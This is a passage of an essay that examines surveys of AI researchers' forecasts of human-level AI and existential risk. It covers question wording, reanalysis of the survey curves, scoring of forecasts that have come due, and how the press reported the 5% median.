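- People may imagine physical work when they read about occupations, but not when they read about tasks.
- Some may have given the date when employers will actually replace everyone.

The last mistake is easy to make. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review drafted mostly by language models and checked by people, describes FAOL as requiring economic deployment, although the survey's definition rules out that requirement. Respondents, who had 15 minutes for the whole survey, could easily have misread the definition too.

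Researchers from the same population gave a date about seventy years later than 2047 when the question mentioned jobs. Whatever the cause of this gap, it is misleading to quote 2047 as the year when researchers expect machines to be able to do all human work.

The answers also depend on the form of the question. Respondents who gave a year for a 50% chance of HLMI put it 17 years away, while for those who gave probabilities for fixed years, the 50% point was 34 years away. That 17-year gap is larger than the 13-year shift between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The shift still seems real, because both surveys combined the two forms of the question, and even 34 years is less than the combined 2022 forecast of 37 years.

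Estimates of small risks may be even less stable. In a study by Ezra Karger and colleagues, college graduates who first saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, gave estimates of existential risk from AI almost a million times lower than those of people asked in a different way. Grace doubts that this undermines the 5% median. She argues that someone who means one in a million would probably type 0 or 1, not 5, and she knows of only one study that has found the effect. The survey's respondents are therefore unlikely to have been rounding up tiny numbers, but many may have had no settled number in mind.

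In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander compares the survey to a 2010 poll in which more people supported letting "gays" serve in the military than letting "homosexuals" do so. Such a change of wording can affect people who make up an answer on the spot, but not those with firm opinions. He suspects that many AI researchers had never thought about human-level AI in the survey's terms.

### A reanalysis with open code

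Adamczewski treats HLMI and FAOL as two versions of one question and gives them equal weight. He also takes the median of the respondents' probabilities at each date, whereas the original analysis takes the mean. The table shows the year in which each combined forecast reaches a given probability. All the figures are his own calculations.

| Analysis | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
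| FAOL, original method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both together, by medians | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

Using medians instead of means narrows the range. A few people who are confident that AI will come soon raise the mean at early dates, and a few firm skeptics lower it at late dates, but neither group affects the median much. Adamczewski has very little confidence that the median is the better choice, so the narrower range is not evidence that researchers are more certain than they seemed.

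He is more confident that a chart should show how much people disagree. The middle half of respondents gave probabilities from 1% to 60% for 2048 and from 25% to 100% for 2103.

He also found a flaw in the original curves. A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it usually can't pass through all three of a respondent's points. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve put it at 99.98%. More than 15% of the fits were extremely poor. However, curves that match every answer exactly produce almost the same combined forecast.

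Before the new code, anyone repeating the analysis had to run a set of notebooks by hand in an undocumented order. The code and the data are public, and AI Impacts plans to use the code for later surveys.

Adamczewski checked 20 publications that cite the 2023 survey. Seven gave a date for HLMI or FAOL, and six of those gave only the HLMI date. *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told*, a post about his work, is therefore right that readers have mostly heard the earlier date. But 2073 comes from blending two conflicting sets of answers, so it is not a more accurate estimate of what researchers believe.

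### Forecasts that have come due

The surveys' short-term forecasts can be compared with events. Levermore (2023) did this for the 32 tasks in the 2016 survey, using the Brier score:

Brier score = average of (forecast probability − outcome)²

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. The researchers scored 0.21, while always answering 50% gives 0.25. Their forecasts implied that AI would reach about nine of the tasks by February 2023, and Levermore judged that it had reached ten. Their score would have been worse if they had expected everything to take one and a half times as long, or to come one and a half times as fast.

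A stricter comparison, which Levermore didn't make, is with someone who also expected AI to manage nine of the 32 tasks but had no idea which, and so gave each a 28% chance. That person would have scored about 0.22. The researchers were right about the overall pace, but their opinions about particular tasks added very little. Those opinions still had some value, since the score worsened to 0.31 when Levermore shuffled the forecasts among the tasks. He also rounded the researchers' probabilities down, which may have made their score worse.

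Alexander scored the same forecasts in 2023 and counted six that were too early and six that were too late. He then scored the 2022 survey, which repeated the questions, and got a much worse result. These are some of the tasks:

| Task | Date forecast in 2016 | Date forecast in 2022 | Year achieved, as judged in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play well enough to win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
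| Write simple Python code from examples | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Write a good high school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Answer questions with no definite answer | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 |
| Beat the best people at the game Angry Birds | 2020 | 2024 | Not yet |
| Fold laundry as well as people | 2021–22 | 2027 | Not yet |

By 2023, nine tasks had been achieved earlier than the 2022 respondents expected, and none later. No task could have been late by then, because the earliest date the respondents had forecast for any task was 2024.

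There is better evidence against the forecasts. Eight of the nine tasks achieved were among 32 that respondents had given less than a 10% chance of happening so soon. If the forecasts were sound, fewer than a tenth of those 32 should have happened, but a quarter did. Alexander's scoring may even be lenient to the forecasters, because he marked two further tasks as achieved when he scored the 2016 survey but not when he scored the 2022 one.

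Some of the tasks in the 2022 survey, including the one about poker, had already been achieved when it was sent out, and respondents may have assumed that they had misunderstood the question. That doesn't explain their forecasts for the five tasks that ChatGPT achieved about three months after the survey closed, which they had expected to take between four and ten years.

Alexander suggests that people pick a number of years that sounds right for a hard but possible problem, and give about the same number whenever someone asks. The surveys were six years apart, and the typical forecast date in the second was three years later than in the first. If Alexander is right, the success of the 2016 forecasts was partly luck.

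The most striking error so far is in mathematics. The 2023 forecast for AI solving a long-standing problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2050. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of these problems, came only three years after the survey. It doesn't strictly meet the survey's definition, which requires AI to solve the problem "without more input from humans", because Alpöge gave Claude some guidance. But the forecast was still much too cautious, since even if the first fully independent solution took until 2030, it would come twenty years early.

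The errors run in both directions. By early 2023, Levermore thought that AI had progressed faster than expected in writing and coding but more slowly in game playing and robotics. The proof adds mathematics to the first group. Moving every date in the surveys earlier would probably improve the forecasts for intellectual work but might make those for physical work worse.

### Whether AI researchers are good forecasters

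Grace and colleagues don't know of any special forecasting skill among their respondents, and they cite research in which experts made poor forecasts about their own subjects. AI researchers also know only part of their field. Someone who works on computer vision may know little about how well machines play poker. Such gaps could explain why respondents gave future dates for things that had already happened.

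Practiced forecasters have had trouble with distant questions too. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the expected date for one version of general AI fell from 2055 to 2033 after GPT-3 appeared, then rose, then dropped sharply in April 2022. Alexander saw little reason for the rise, and thought the later drop followed papers that mostly confirmed what people already believed. Across 56 narrower questions about AI, Metaculus did better than a simple statistical rule, but by a smaller margin than on its questions overall.

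Forecasts seem to be more accurate for short-term questions about things that are easy to measure. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reviews forecasts that volunteers made for 2025. Taken together, the forecasts were about right on benchmark scores, too low on revenue growth, and too high on how much the public would care about AI.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel called LEAP, made up of experts, including AI scientists and economists, and "superforecasters", people with exceptional forecasting records. LEAP's *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* covers a round from April and May 2026. One question was when AI will outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming this happens within the century. The median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047.

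So forecasting skill made little difference to the answer. Both dates are surprisingly close to AI Impacts' 2047 for HLMI, given that the LEAP milestone leaves out physical work and the panel had seen two and a half more years of rapid progress. The wording may be part of the reason. LEAP asked about occupations, and questions using that word got much later dates in AI Impacts' surveys.

### What other surveys found

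O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, report a larger survey with a very different emphasis. In the summer of 2024 they invited 99,516 AI preprint authors, without offering payment, and analyzed 4,260 replies, about 4% of those invited. Their reported response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the survey. Grace criticized them for excluding a fifth of the completed surveys. They kept only replies from people who had clicked "yes" on the consent form, which presumably explains the exclusions.

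O'Donovan and colleagues asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3.4% of the answers mentioned existential risk. They consider this a corrective to the attention existential risk receives, but they counted alignment and control (4.0%) and disempowerment (1.0%) separately. The three categories together could make up as much as 8.4% of answers, depending on how much they overlap. The most common worry, malicious use, made up only 10.6%.

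This result is compatible with AI Impacts' 5% median. A researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry most about something that seems almost certain, such as criminals using AI. AI Impacts' respondents, too, were most concerned about false information and manipulation. The newer survey is good evidence of what researchers worry about most, but it doesn't show how likely they think a catastrophe is.

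O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking researchers for probabilities at all, because they think it treats them as having special knowledge of the future and hides how uncertain and varied their views are. This is a fair criticism of headlines that quote a single number, but less fair of AI Impacts' own reports, which describe the disagreement at length.

In a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Luye Bao and colleagues, 41% saw both high risks and high benefits. Similarly, although the questions were quite different, 64% of AI Impacts' respondents gave some probability to both an extremely good and an extremely bad outcome.

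Selection could also have skewed the survey that Sandle reported in November 2026, in which more than half of researchers favored slowing or stopping frontier development. By the formula above, a 55% majority would shrink to 38% if supporters of a slowdown were twice as likely to respond as other researchers. The respondents had also seen three more years of AI progress than those surveyed in 2023, when 35% preferred slower progress.

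### How the press used the 5%

Scientific American reported that when AI Impacts released the 2023 results in January 2024, the headlines were variations on the claim that researchers see a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. The 5% was the median answer, not an estimate the respondents agreed on. Half of them gave at least 5% and the rest gave less, and the question covered permanent disempowerment as well as extinction. The median was also the less alarming average, since the mean answer to the most general extinction question was 16%.

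Some critics suspected that AI Impacts' funders, several of whom support work on existential risk, had influenced the questions. Grace replied that she had written one of the best pieces arguing against the case for extinction. She later added that it would be strange to spend around $100,000 on payments to reduce bias if the aim were to please donors who wanted it. Her replies make deliberate distortion unlikely, but people who care about a risk may write more questions about it even without pressure from donors.

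Other coverage simplified different results. VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* took its headline from the HLMI date, as most of the academic papers did. TIME's *Katja Grace*, a 2024 profile, noted that researchers' views vary widely but said they all agree on the need to prioritize safety research. In the survey, 70% of respondents wanted society to give safety research more priority.
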